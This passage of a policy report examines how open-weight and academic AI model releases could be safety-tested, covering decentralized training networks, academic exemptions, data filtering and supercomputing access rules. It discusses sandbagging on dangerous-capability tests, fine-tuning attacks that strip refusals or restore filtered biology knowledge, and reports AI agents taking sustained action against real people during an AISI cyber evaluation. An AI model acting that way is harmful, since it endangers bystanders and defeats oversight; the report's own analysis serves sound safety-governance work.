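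Whether decentralization lowers risk depends on which risk worries you most and on whether the network can make a difficult decision quickly. No network has yet had to shut down a dangerous frontier model, so there is little evidence that one could.

### Testing inside the protocol

A network could require testing in its rules. Psyche already pauses between epochs while participants save the model. In principle, its smart contract could block the next epoch until evaluators had submitted a satisfactory result. Testing during training has an advantage over testing only at the end, because if the network stops early, participants are left with copies of a weaker model.

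Testing would have to continue until the end of training, though. In its last phase, Covenant-72B trained on 14.2 billion tokens of higher-quality data, about 1.3% of the total. Its score on MMLU, the general knowledge exam, rose from 62.5% to 67.1%. A network that ran its last test just before that phase would have missed the improvement. Dangerous abilities could also appear during later fine-tuning, which may happen outside the network.

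The network would also need to trust the results. Nous has a theoretical plan for verifying that participants trained honestly, but calls a practical version "still an open problem". Two identical chips can produce slightly different outputs from the same data, so the verification software has to allow some variation, and a dishonest participant can keep false results within that range. Participants who run a safety test could also cheat, particularly if a bad result would end their income.

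Dangerous-capability tests are especially difficult for an open network. If everyone can see the questions, participants can train the model to fail them on purpose, and some of the questions may themselves be hazardous. If the questions are secret, participants have to trust whoever keeps them. A government institute or qualified nonprofit could keep them, but the protocol would then depend on a central body, which its designers were trying to avoid.

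Participants in Psyche and in Covenant-72B's network already had full copies of the weights, so a vote could not come before anyone assembled them. In networks like these, a vote could stop an official release and cut off rewards, but any participant could still publish its own copy.

The vote would mean more if each participant held only one block, although backup copies weaken it. Imagine a model in 20 blocks, and suppose that after a vote against release each holder has an independent 50% chance of leaking its block anyway. If there is only one holder per block, all 20 must leak:

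0.5^20 ≈ 1 in a million

A network that expects people to drop out will want spare copies. With five holders per block, a leak needs only one willing holder for each:

(1 − 0.5^5)^20 ≈ 53%

Real participants would not behave independently, and some might fear prosecution, but the spare copies that protect a network from breakdowns would still make it easier to ignore a vote. Keeping the blocks apart would not prevent misuse either, because under BlockTrain's design the model can answer requests without being assembled in one place.

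Someone outside the vote must therefore be able to enforce the result when a model fails its test. One option is to let a responsible institution hold the only copy of an essential block of the model until the model passes. The other participants would have to retrain that block before they could use the model without the institution's approval. The institution would need good security and a reliable backup, and participants would have to accept that it could refuse to release the block. The network would then have an identifiable body that could answer for the release, which it probably has to accept if the test is to be enforceable.

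## Should academic and nonprofit releases be excused from testing?

Most models from universities and nonprofits probably add little danger today, because anyone can already download a stronger one published by a company. That is a good reason to excuse weak models from expensive tests, whoever made them, but not to excuse universities as such, which is roughly what New York does when it exempts their academic research.

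### The case for an exemption

Supporters of an exemption can first point out that Apertus 1.5 lagged well behind other common open models at hacking, so a criminal who could choose any of them would have little reason to use it. They can argue that a full set of dangerous-capability evaluations would take up scarce specialists' time to confirm what those specialists already expected.

Compliance can also cost a small organization nearly as much as it costs a large one. Suppose writing a safety framework, hiring outside testers and securing hazardous material cost $2 million. That would be 4% of annual revenue for a nonprofit with $50 million, but 0.01% for a company with $20 billion.

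Openness has safety benefits. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that some safety research, including some of AISI's own, requires access to a model's weights. Open models can also help defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used Z.AI's GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organization SaferAI, calls that overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. GLM-5.2 came from a company, so the episode supports open models generally and an academic exemption only indirectly.

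If testing were compulsory and expensive, perhaps only a few rich companies would still release large models. TechCrunch's *New York passes a bill to prevent AI-fueled disasters* reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worried that the 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act could hurt "smaller companies". State senator Andrew Gounardes replied that he had designed the bill not to apply to them.

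### Regulating organizations by their spending

A more principled way to spare small developers is to base the law on how much an organization spends. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) suggest covering developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The figure is only an illustration, but a threshold near that level would exempt nearly every university and nonprofit, along with most start-ups.

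They object to compute thresholds partly because OpenAI's o1-mini, released in 2024, could beat many larger models at coding though it almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. They also argue that many risks come from how a company behaves. It might let a foreign government steal an algorithm, fail to vet its employees, or use a powerful model internally without releasing it. Rules about individual models would miss much of this. A high spending threshold would also let regulators, who have few technical experts, focus on the five to ten American firms at the frontier.

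For universities, a spending test would be much fairer than the revenue test in the state laws, because it would ignore tuition and hospital income.

But the argument fits open releases badly. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies with banks, whose products can become dangerous overnight if management fails. They contrast this with drugs, which rarely become riskier after they ship through anything the maker does. A published model is much more like a drug because its developer no longer runs it, so the best time to examine it is before release.

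Ball and Ramakrishnan also concede that a spending test would miss dangerous models from smaller developers if dangerous abilities spread widely, and they say they have no very good answer to that problem. A highly capable academic release would be an example of the problem.

### The case against an exemption

Opponents of an exemption reply that a developer's nonprofit status doesn't affect how much harm its model can do. An attacker could do the same things with identical weights whether a charity or a listed company released them.

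Academic models also may not stay behind. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot trained its open-weight model Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, less than the Swiss team used for Apertus. Yet Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch's index of general ability, close to the 150 of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released less than six months earlier. A shortage of computing therefore can't be the only reason Apertus lags, and better data or training methods could narrow the gap.

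A mistake would also be permanent, since nobody can recall published weights. And an exemption would give companies a reason to release their riskier models through a university partner.

### How much does a late release add?

The danger that a release adds depends on how soon people would have had something similar anyway. As a rough rule:

added harm ≈ extra harm per month × months until someone else publishes a comparable model

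If a comparable open model is already available, the number of months is zero. Nobody can measure the monthly harm reliably, but Epoch AI and AISI have estimated how long open models take to match closed ones. The most recent estimate cited here is from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its research.

| Estimate | What it measures | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability on many benchmarks | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
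| AISI, July 2026 | 70 short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking ability | 6 to 7 months |

For its May estimate, Epoch took the best open model available on each day from January to late May, then looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The stricter version requires the open model to score higher than the leading model. AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on short tasks, but matched only the older Opus 4.5 in a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

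On these figures, if a university matched the best closed model at hacking and published the weights, everyone would get that ability perhaps four to seven months earlier than otherwise. Defenders with access to closed models would lose months they could have used to repair their systems. If the university's model only matched last year's open models, releasing it would not make any new hacking ability public.

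The estimates don't show how far a typical academic model trails, because they describe the best open models, which mostly come from companies. AISI tested only hacking and warns against drawing conclusions about anything else. A university's model could be mediocre at hacking but unusually good at biology.

The true gap in general ability may also be wider than Epoch's figure. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch accepts that open models tend to do worse on private tests, and adds that companies sometimes don't release their most capable models. AISI probably overestimated the gap it measured, since it made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models.

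An average lag is also a weak basis for forecasting. AISI does not claim that open models will match the large jumps in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. The Decoder reported that AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 and found that it scored higher than any previous open-weight model but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin. CAISI had reached much the same conclusion about GLM-5.2.

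But a model can be dangerous even if it is behind the most capable ones. In October 2026 Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each. Epoch estimated that the model was six or seven months behind the best closed models.

The argument that a late release adds little risk also holds only if other developers keep publishing. Epoch lists Meta's Muse Spark and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, both from spring 2026, as available only through an online service. If every company withheld its dangerous models, the first university to publish one would add a lot of risk.

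### How heavy is the burden?

Existing laws require little of small developers, so the cost argument is mostly about future rules. Its strength depends on the threshold at which those rules would apply.

The 2025 version of the RAISE Act covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing to train. The hypothetical $2 million in compliance costs would add 2% to a $100 million project. At the same price per operation, a model at the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations would cost about $10 million to train. The $2 million would add 20% to that, so a rule that is affordable at the RAISE Act's threshold could be a serious obstacle at the EU's.

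Universities also often receive computing time instead of cash, and they can't use that time to pay a biosecurity specialist. But running a test that someone else has written can be cheap. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack by GLM-5.2 cost about $46. The Apertus team's manual review also suggests that a university can do useful testing without a large company's budget.

### Would companies release models through universities?

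Companies might use universities to evade testing rules, but joint releases alone don't show that any are doing so. Such partnerships are normal in research. For example, Epoch credits GLM-4.6, an open model from September 2025, to both Z.AI and Tsinghua University. Companies have also had little to gain from New York's academic exemption so far, because the RAISE Act does not take effect until January 2027.

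Economic theory gives some reason to worry that companies would adjust their releases just to qualify for an exemption. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) examines how a developer might respond if a regulator excused open-source models from certain duties. The developer chooses a level of openness between 0 and 1 and pays a penalty if it falls below the regulator's threshold. Depending on the costs, its best choice can be to open its AI model just enough to meet the threshold. The analysis doesn't include universities, but a company that would change its licence to win an exemption might also partner with a university to get one.

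Ball and Ramakrishnan note that courts and regulators can already deal with companies that split themselves up to avoid a rule, for example by asking whether the parts are under common control. But an independent university that accepted a company's data, staff and computing might well not count as under the company's control. It would be simpler to refuse the exemption whenever a company supplied most of the resources for a model.

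### The AI Alliance's campaign

The AI Alliance, which campaigned against the RAISE Act, includes New York University, Cornell and Carnegie Mellon, as well as Meta, IBM and Hugging Face. It is unclear whether the universities supported the campaign. *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged* (Field, 2025, The Verge) reported that the Alliance had probably spent between $17,000 and $25,000 on advertisements that may have reached more than two million people. The advertisements, titled "The RAISE Act will stifle job growth", began on 23 November 2025.

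The Verge asked nine academic members whether they knew about the campaign. Only Northeastern University replied, and it gave no comment before publication. The article's headline describes universities as part of the push against the bill, which is true of their membership but is little evidence of their views. The advertising campaign was also small compared with the multimillion-dollar lobbying effort by technology interests that the San Francisco Public Press described.

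The AI Alliance objected to the bill that the legislature passed in June 2025. It argued that open developers could not foresee or control what strangers did with a model, so they could not judge whether a release created an "unreasonable risk". It considered the 72-hour deadline for reporting unauthorized use infeasible for weights that anyone could download. It also warned that company laboratories might stop working with academics in New York, because the bill would exempt universities but not companies.

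The objection about unreasonable risk was serious, but it no longer applies because Governor Kathy Hochul's rewrite dropped the ban on such releases. The Alliance also exaggerated the bill's reach. It said that spending $5 million on computing could bring a developer under the Act, but the figure in a New York State Senate document supporting the bill was more than $100 million.

The Alliance complained that the academic exemption "does not address safety concerns" about models from universities, and it criticized the bill for ignoring what models can do. Both points are good reasons to test a capable academic model.

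### Four possible rules

A full exemption is the simplest rule and burdens researchers least. It does little harm while academic models are weak, but if a university trained a dangerous model, the exemption would allow its release without testing. Companies looking for a way around the law would also find this rule the most attractive.

Excusing only models below a certain level of capability would match the risk much better. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if dangerous abilities trigger a law, developers have a reason not to look for them. Legislators could avoid this by exempting a model only if its developer runs a short standard set of tests and the model scores clearly below widely used open models. A developer that skipped the short tests would have to run the full set. The law would also need a fixed ceiling on exempt models' capability in fields such as biology, because otherwise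 the permitted level would rise with every new open release.

The state laws already give small developers lighter duties, such as publishing a basic report. These duties cost very little, and a good report would show whether anyone had tested the model. But they would not stop a university from releasing a dangerous, untested model.

Requiring the same tests of every developer, with public funding to help pay for them, would treat identical models alike and still let universities afford to release theirs. New York has some of the necessary staff and equipment. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* reports that Governor Hochul launched a state testing programme at Binghamton University in November 2026, with more than 80 scientists and computing power from Empire AI. However, the programme can study only what companies disclose publicly. It would therefore get an open model's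 weights only after release, which would be too late, unless the developer chose to share them earlier.

The best rule would probably combine the capability exemption with public funding. Every developer above a compute threshold would run the short tests, and most academic models would need nothing further. The state would pay for full testing of the few university and nonprofit models that came near the ceiling, and their developers would have to keep the weights private until the results were in.

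## How could a release with no budget be tested?

A university could probably run a minimum credible test of an open model for about $100,000, mostly for people's time. A study of how much the model helps human volunteers could triple the cost, but few academic models would need one. Free software, staged screening and evidence from similar models can reduce the cost. Help from public evaluators is harder to get, because the main ones work mostly with large companies.

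### What a minimum test costs

A credible test has to measure what the model can do in biology and hacking, both before and after someone removes its refusals and trains it further. It also needs red-teaming, in which specialists spend days trying to get dangerous help from the model, because standard questions miss a lot.

Developers rarely publish what their tests cost, but figures exist for two of the items. AISI's estimate of $46 for one long simulated attack implies that 100 attempts would cost $4,600. For modification tests, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, a study by EleutherAI and AISI, report that a fine-tuning attack on a model with 6.9 billion parameters took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. They ran four such attacks. A model with 70 billion parameters needs about ten times as much computing, so at an assumed $3 per chip-hour, four attacks would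 cost:

4 × 2 × 17 × (70 ÷ 6.9) × $3 ≈ $4,100

The other figures in the table are rough estimates, with specialists at $5,000 a week and an engineer at $3,000.

| Item | What it pays for | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated benchmarks | Published question sets and 100 simulated attacks | $5,000 | AISI's price per attack |
| Modification test | Four fine-tuning attacks | $4,000 | Published chip time, assumed price |
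| Biology red-teaming | Two specialists for three weeks | $30,000 | Estimate |
| Cyber red-teaming | Two specialists for three weeks | $30,000 | Estimate |
| Running the tests | One engineer for ten weeks | $30,000 | Estimate |
| Human study | 160 volunteers, supervisors and secure premises | $200,000 | Estimate |

Without the human study, the total is $99,000. That would add about 1% to the cost of a model that took $10 million to train, which is roughly what it costs to reach the EU's threshold. The modification test included in that total is much less thorough than the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss.

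Human studies are expensive because they need so many people. Researchers give one group the model and another group only the internet, then compare how many in each group complete a task. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, they need roughly:

people per group ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' success rates. If the model raises success from 20% to 40%, each group needs about 78 people. If it raises success only to 30%, each group needs about 290, and almost no university could afford the study.

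### What free tools leave out

EleutherAI's evaluation harness runs a model on published questions and scores its answers. AISI's free program, Inspect, can also test a model that uses software tools over many steps. With these two, a small team needs to write very little testing software.

Good test questions cost much more to produce than the software that runs them. O'Brien and colleagues cite a cost of more than $200,000 for building WMDP, the hazardous-knowledge benchmark, and it still has serious flaws. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on its biology questions, where random guessing would score 25%. Three language models scored between 50% and 55% when they saw only the possible answers.

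O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 questions that all three models could guess, which left 868. They also ran a version that doesn't show the model the answer choices. Any university can copy both versions for free, but they still test facts. Somebody has to judge whether a model's laboratory instructions would work, and no free tool does that.

The most useful hazardous material is also restricted. Researchers must apply for access to the collection of biology papers behind WMDP, and O'Brien and colleagues did not release the text they filtered out of their training data. A university can promise to store such material securely and discipline staff who leak it, but an online group of volunteers, some using pseudonyms, would struggle to make the same promise.

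Cyber tests can also affect people outside the test. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents with internet access had taken sustained action against real people during one of its evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the fixes, including tighter controls on internet access and monitoring tests as they run. If this can happen at a government institute, a student shouldn't run hacking tests on a laptop with an ordinary internet connection.

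### Cheap tests first

Since most academic models lag behind public ones, few of them should need the full test. A developer could test in four stages:

1. Run the question sets and short hacking tasks on the model and on a copy without refusals, and run the same tests on the strongest public open models.
2. Fine-tune the copy on biology and hacking material, then repeat the tests.
3. Bring in specialists if any score crosses a line set in advance, or beats the public models.
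4. Pay for a human study only if the specialists think the model could substantially help a novice.

On the estimates above, the first two stages cost $39,000, including the engineer. If one model in ten went on to the specialists, the average cost per model would be:

$39,000 + 0.1 × $60,000 = $45,000

The developer has to allow for chance when it sets a threshold. If a model gets about half of 868 questions right, its score has a margin of error of about 3.3 percentage points, and the gap between two such scores has a margin of about 4.7 points. So a university whose model scores two points below a public rival has not shown that its model is weaker.

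Public institutes' results on open models provide useful comparisons, at least for hacking. For example, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a complete working attack.

Low scores on long attacks are less reassuring than low scores on short tasks. AISI's simulated corporate network has about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to get through. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, AISI cannot tell whether a model that fails there lacks hacking skill or just loses track of a long plan. If the problem is planning, someone could later fix it with better software around the same weights.

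The main weakness of staged screening is that a model can be dangerous in a way the cheap tests don't measure. Specialists could estimate how often this happens by examining a small random sample of the models that passed. Each university would pay little if several shared the expense.

### When another model's tests will do

A developer can sometimes rely on tests of someone else's model, as the EU's Code of Practice already allows in some cases. If specialists have found one model harmless, a second model that is weaker at everything relevant should be harmless too. This works best when the models are closely related. For example, the smaller Apertus models scored below the larger ones on WMDP in both versions, so specialists who had cleared the larger model would have little reason to repeat their work on the smaller one.

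Evidence about safeguards transfers less easily from one model to another. Harmful requests that included images succeeded more often against the smaller Apertus 1.5 model than against the larger one. Fine-tuning can also break a safeguard by accident. O'Brien and colleagues found that training models on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics.

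Similar general ability isn't enough either. Two of their models scored 44.9% and 44.8% on MMLU. On the biology questions without answer choices, the first scored 36.3% and the second 26.8%, because the second was trained without most of the hazardous material. A university that compared only MMLU scores would have treated the two models as equivalent.

Before relying on another developer's test results, a university should modify its own model and the other developer's in the same way, then run the same cheap tests on both in each dangerous field. It should also check that specialists tested the other model, since few open models come with thorough evaluations.

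### Asking a public evaluator

AISI tests unreleased models under voluntary agreements with major developers, as The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reported in October 2026. AISI says it also works with the wider research community, and its staff helped EleutherAI with *Deep Ignorance*. But that was a joint research project, and it is unclear whether AISI would test a university's model on request. Its capacity is also limited. After the incident in its cyber tests, it paused its highest-risk evaluations and resumed most of its work only around the start of October.

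CAISI, its American counterpart, has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, and had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. Developers often give it versions of their models with weakened or missing safeguards, which is what testing an open model requires. However, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes CAISI as industry's main contact in government for testing commercial AI systems, so a university isn't an obvious fit. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that CAISI has no permanent legal standing, so a university couldn't count on its help several years from now.

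CAISI examines open models from developers it has no agreement with, but apparently after they are published. Hansen reports in *NIST Seeks Industry to Host AI Models for National Security Reviews* that in early 2026 CAISI looked for companies that could quickly run newly released open-weight models for its evaluations.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, also runs a programme called AI Technology Evaluation that anyone can enter. NIST (2026) says the programme aims to cover leading academic and open-source models and will test submissions in the order they arrive. It keeps its test data secret, so developers can't train on the answers. But it will accept very few models in its first phase, and it doesn't test for misuse. NIST's *FAQs* list the first subjects as quantum dots, genomics data and events in videos. The programme also publishes every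 result, which would be a bad idea for some biology tests. Still, it shows that a government laboratory can accept a model without first negotiating an agreement with a large company.

The White House's voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities might eventually help. In August 2026, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* reported that officials were preparing to include powerful open-weight models. The framework was still unpublished a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so a university could not check whether it qualified.

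New York's new centre at Binghamton University looks like the most natural partner for another university. Its researchers will examine whether AI systems are secure, can be manipulated or produce dangerous results, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*. Binghamton University says the centre has commitments of $55 million, with $30 million from the Bloomberg co-founder Tom Secunda and $25 million in capital investment from the state. But the centre's announced purpose is to check companies' work, and it is unclear whether it will accept models from universities or volunteers.

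All of these bodies could solve much of the problem by reserving a few places a year for developers without revenue. Ten full tests at $100,000 each would cost $1 million. A developer should write to them before training ends, because an evaluator that hears about a model a week before its release can do very little.

### Leaving hazardous biology out of the training data

A developer can also reduce the danger before testing by filtering the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues removed text about hazardous biology from models' training data, then measured how hard it was to teach them the subject.

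The team began with a list of 6,178 technical terms that a language model had extracted from papers on dangerous biology. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training data. The strictest version of the filter removed all the others. A milder version used a small classifier to check those documents and keep the harmless ones. The version that needed the most computation used 0.83% as much as training the model.

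The team then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. One training run took about five days on 128 chips, and a computing contract worth $476,000 covered all the runs. The mixed filter in the table used the strict method for most of training and the classifier in the final phase. Random guessing would score about 25% on each test.

| Test | No filter | Strict filter | Mixed filter |
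|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Hazardous biology, no choices shown | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |

Filtering therefore removed most of the measurable hazardous knowledge with little loss of general knowledge. To test whether an attacker could restore the hazardous knowledge, the team fine-tuned the models on the biology papers behind WMDP. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, whereas people can usually undo earlier safeguards within a few hundred steps.

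That is a big improvement, but 10,000 steps is still not much in absolute terms. At $3 per chip-hour, the attack used about $100 of computing, so an attacker with $1,000 could run a much longer one. O'Brien and colleagues concede this and suggest that the real obstacle is good training material, which might cost tens of thousands of dollars to assemble. Their argument is plausible for a lone attacker but less convincing over several years, because only one person has to assemble the material and post it online.

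Circuit breaking made it harder for filtered models to use a dangerous paper supplied by the user, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the paper. Adding deliberately false biology to the training data often made the filtered models score higher on the hazardous questions.

The experiment used only fairly weak, text-only models without chat training, and tested them only on questions about facts. O'Brien and colleagues expect filtering to work for precise knowledge but not for tendencies such as toxic language or willingness to help with crimes. Filtering may also be difficult for hacking, since much of what a hacker needs to know is ordinary programming.

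Later research mostly supports the approach. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tested models of up to 1.8 billion parameters and found that filtering resisted fine-tuning better than a leading method for removing knowledge from a finished model. At the largest size, though, filtering out whole documents made the attacker use only 1.5 times as many tokens, compared with 13 times for filtering out individual tokens.

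Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further by repeatedly training a model away from medicine while it was still learning everything else. Restoring its medical knowledge then took more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text as after filtering alone. Their model had only a billion parameters, and a developer would not want to suppress all of medicine, so the result still needs to be repeated on a larger model and a narrower subject.

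Labelling the data is the hardest practical problem. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) notes that accurate labels are difficult to get at scale. It proposes a method, meant to tolerate labelling mistakes, that confines unwanted knowledge to parts of the model that developers can then delete. Models that work with DNA or proteins are less well understood. The developers of Evo 2 left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of the training data, but *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites research in which fine-tuning on viral genomes improved some of the dangerous abilities.

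A university about to train a large language model can still filter its training data with little extra compute. The compute needed depends on the number of documents, not on the size of the model. Running the same filter on the 15 trillion tokens used to train Apertus would take about 2.3 × 10²¹ operations, or 0.03% of the training compute. The team would need to extend the filter beyond English and have people check the results. It would also have to decide to filter before training, so filtering can't help a project that starts from somebody else's finished weights.

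### Releasing in stages

Staged access gives a developer with little money more time to find free help. The developer could first give the weights to a few trusted testers, then let the public use the model through a website, and publish the weights only if neither stage revealed a serious problem. During the website stage, the developer can still correct the model or shut it down.

This isn't free. Running a 70-billion-parameter model on eight chips at $3 an hour each costs about $17,000 a month, before anyone has dealt with users' complaints. Every tester who holds the weights could also leak them. If 15 organizations each had an independent 2% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be:

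1 − 0.98¹⁵ ≈ 26%

The developer should therefore run the first two stages of screening itself and give the weights only to testers who need them. Everyone else can use the website.

Staged access also conflicts with the purpose of many of these projects. A researcher in a poor country may have to wait while well-connected institutions use the model, and a temporary restriction can easily become permanent. A published end date would help, as long as the developer can postpone it when a test goes badly.

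### Who decides when a test goes badly

A public evaluator will not usually decide whether a model is released. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* notes that AISI gives its findings to the developer and does not approve or ban models. The developer of a university model may be a professor who has spent two years on it and promised a funder a release date.

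Before it sees any scores, the team should write down which results would delay the release and who would decide. That person should have enough technical knowledge to understand the results and should not depend on the release for a promotion or a grant. If the specialists disagree, the team should keep the weights private until the specialists reach agreement.

If the test result is bad, the university has few cheap options. More refusal training won't be enough. Retraining from scratch on filtered data would have cost about $47,000 in chip time for one of the small models in *Deep Ignorance*, but millions of dollars for a model the size of Apertus. The university could instead keep the model on its own servers or publish a weaker version. Either would disappoint people who wanted the full weights, but would preserve much of the work.

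Before testing, a volunteer project also has to decide who holds the only complete copy of the weights. In a network with no owner, a bad test result could at least give defenders some warning, even if nobody can stop the release.

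## Could public supercomputing centers require testing?

Public supercomputing centres could make testing a condition of using their machines, and they could raise the issue earlier than almost anyone else. A university that wants to train a large model usually has to apply for time on a public machine, explain its plans to reviewers and stay within a fixed number of hours. European and British centres already consider scientific merit, security or export controls, but they don't appear to require a safety test before a team publishes its weights. Their rules mostly encourage release by instructing researchers to share their results.

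### Foreseeing a large model

Centres ration computing in chip-hours, meaning one chip running for one hour. During training, a modern AI chip such as Nvidia's H100 might manage 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of its advertised peak. At that speed:

operations per chip-hour: 4 × 10^14 × 3,600 ≈ 1.44 × 10^18

chip-hours needed for 10^25 FLOP: 10^25 ÷ (1.44 × 10^18) ≈ 7 million

A centre could hardly overlook a request that size. Britain's Isambard-AI, in Bristol, has 5,280 AI chips, according to *The Isambards* (Williams, 2025), and training the model would take 55 days using all of them. The University of Bristol, which runs the machine, controls 5% of its time, so training the model on that share alone would take three years.

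Reaching the American threshold of 10^26 would occupy the whole of Isambard-AI for about 18 months, and no centre is likely to give one project that much time. Europe's planned "gigafactories", which Pelegrin (2026) describes as sites with more than 100,000 advanced AI processors each, could reach it much faster. If each chip ran at the same speed as Isambard-AI's, 100,000 of them would pass 10^25 in three days and 10^26 in a month.

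Chip-hours alone can give a wrong estimate of compute, because chips differ in speed. BLOOM was trained on older chips, so the speed assumed above would give an estimate four times its actual compute. For newer chips, the estimate could be too low. A centre should therefore also ask for the planned number of parameters and training tokens, calculate a second estimate from them, and check that the two roughly agree. Reviewers at IT4Innovations, a Czech supercomputing centre, already assess whether applicants have estimated their computing needs properly, though presumably to avoid waste.

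The hours also don't include the compute used to train any existing model the team starts from. A British scheme for smaller projects offers up to 10,000 chip-hours over three months, according to a notice on Startup Networks. That is enough to train an existing 70-billion-parameter model on about 34 billion more tokens, far more than it takes to remove its refusals. Centers therefore need to ask applicants which model, if any, they are starting from, as well as how many hours they want.

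### What reviewers check now

EuroHPC JU, the body through which the EU and its partner countries buy and share supercomputers, gives researchers free computing time. Under its *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025), a proposal goes through a technical review, and experts then judge its excellence, innovation and impact, and quality of implementation. For small trials at its AI Factories, support centres built around its AI machines, it checks only eligibility and technical fit, within two working days.

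EuroHPC has a legal basis for asking more. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards an EuroHPC initiative* (2024) limits access to the AI machines to proposals for "trustworthy and ethical" AI in line with EU values. It makes testing and evaluation one of the machines' main uses and requires AI Factories to help users with both. But it doesn't define "trustworthy", so a reviewer could approve a model because its purpose seemed good, without asking for test results.

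The European Parliament wanted firmer criteria, based on "ethics by design" and the ethics appraisal the EU uses for research grants. It approved them as part of a package by 525 votes to 32, according to Parltrack, a site that tracks EU legislation. The Council didn't have to follow Parliament's opinion, and its text left the criteria out. The criteria would have been an improvement, although an ethics appraisal can easily focus on privacy and consent and leave out what a finished model could do.

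The rules on sharing results are much clearer. EuroHPC's founding regulation, on EUR-Lex, requires most users to take an open-science approach to what they learn on the machines. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) goes further. It allows free computing time for European projects that build "open-frontier AI models", on the condition that they make their models widely available to public authorities, scientists and businesses. The paragraph that creates this offer does not mention testing.

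The AI Act would normally require testing of a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, even if the computing center did not. The European Commission also says that AI gigafactories will support innovation while ensuring compliance with AI governance frameworks. EuroHPC's governing board sets the conditions for using the EU's share of gigafactory time, so it could add a testing requirement without a new law. The largest gap in required testing is for models like Apertus, which fall below the Act's threshold but are large enough to warrant a test.

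EuroHPC JU says that after a project, AI Factory users generally have to acknowledge the supercomputer in their publications, help with events and submit a report. The model's weights may already be public by then.

Isambard-AI's rules pay more attention to security. The government's science department allocates most of the time. A 2024 briefing hosted by STFC (2024), one of Britain's research councils, gave the national funding body UKRI discretion over how people use the machine and who gets priority. Under the University of Bristol's *Access Terms*, users must:

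- comply with British and American export controls and with research-security principles
- follow the EU AI Act where it applies, and any British laws on AI
- answer background checks accurately, and send data only to approved locations
- avoid commercial use, and make their results freely available

The main terms have no clause on testing a model or publishing its weights. A team could release a dangerous model without breaking any of them, and the clause on results would encourage the release.

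Other public programmes also judge proposals mainly on scientific merit and on whether the team can use the machine well. GENCI does this for Jean Zay in France, CSCS for Alps in Switzerland, and the US Department of Energy for its largest computers. The department's laboratories also screen foreign users and export-controlled work. It is unclear whether any of these bodies puts conditions on releasing model weights. The same is true of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), an American pilot programme that gives researchers computing time.

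Jean Zay offers a partial precedent, where a stakeholders' committee could veto BigScience's data but not BLOOM's release. A committee that can reject a dataset could reasonably ask for a test report too.

### A workable condition

A center could add four requirements for any model expected to take more than 10^24 operations to train, or about 700,000 chip-hours. This threshold would have covered Apertus but not BLOOM.

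1. The application gives the model's expected total compute, including work on other machines and any weights the team starts from.
2. It includes a test plan, and names the people who will run the tests and the person who can delay the release.
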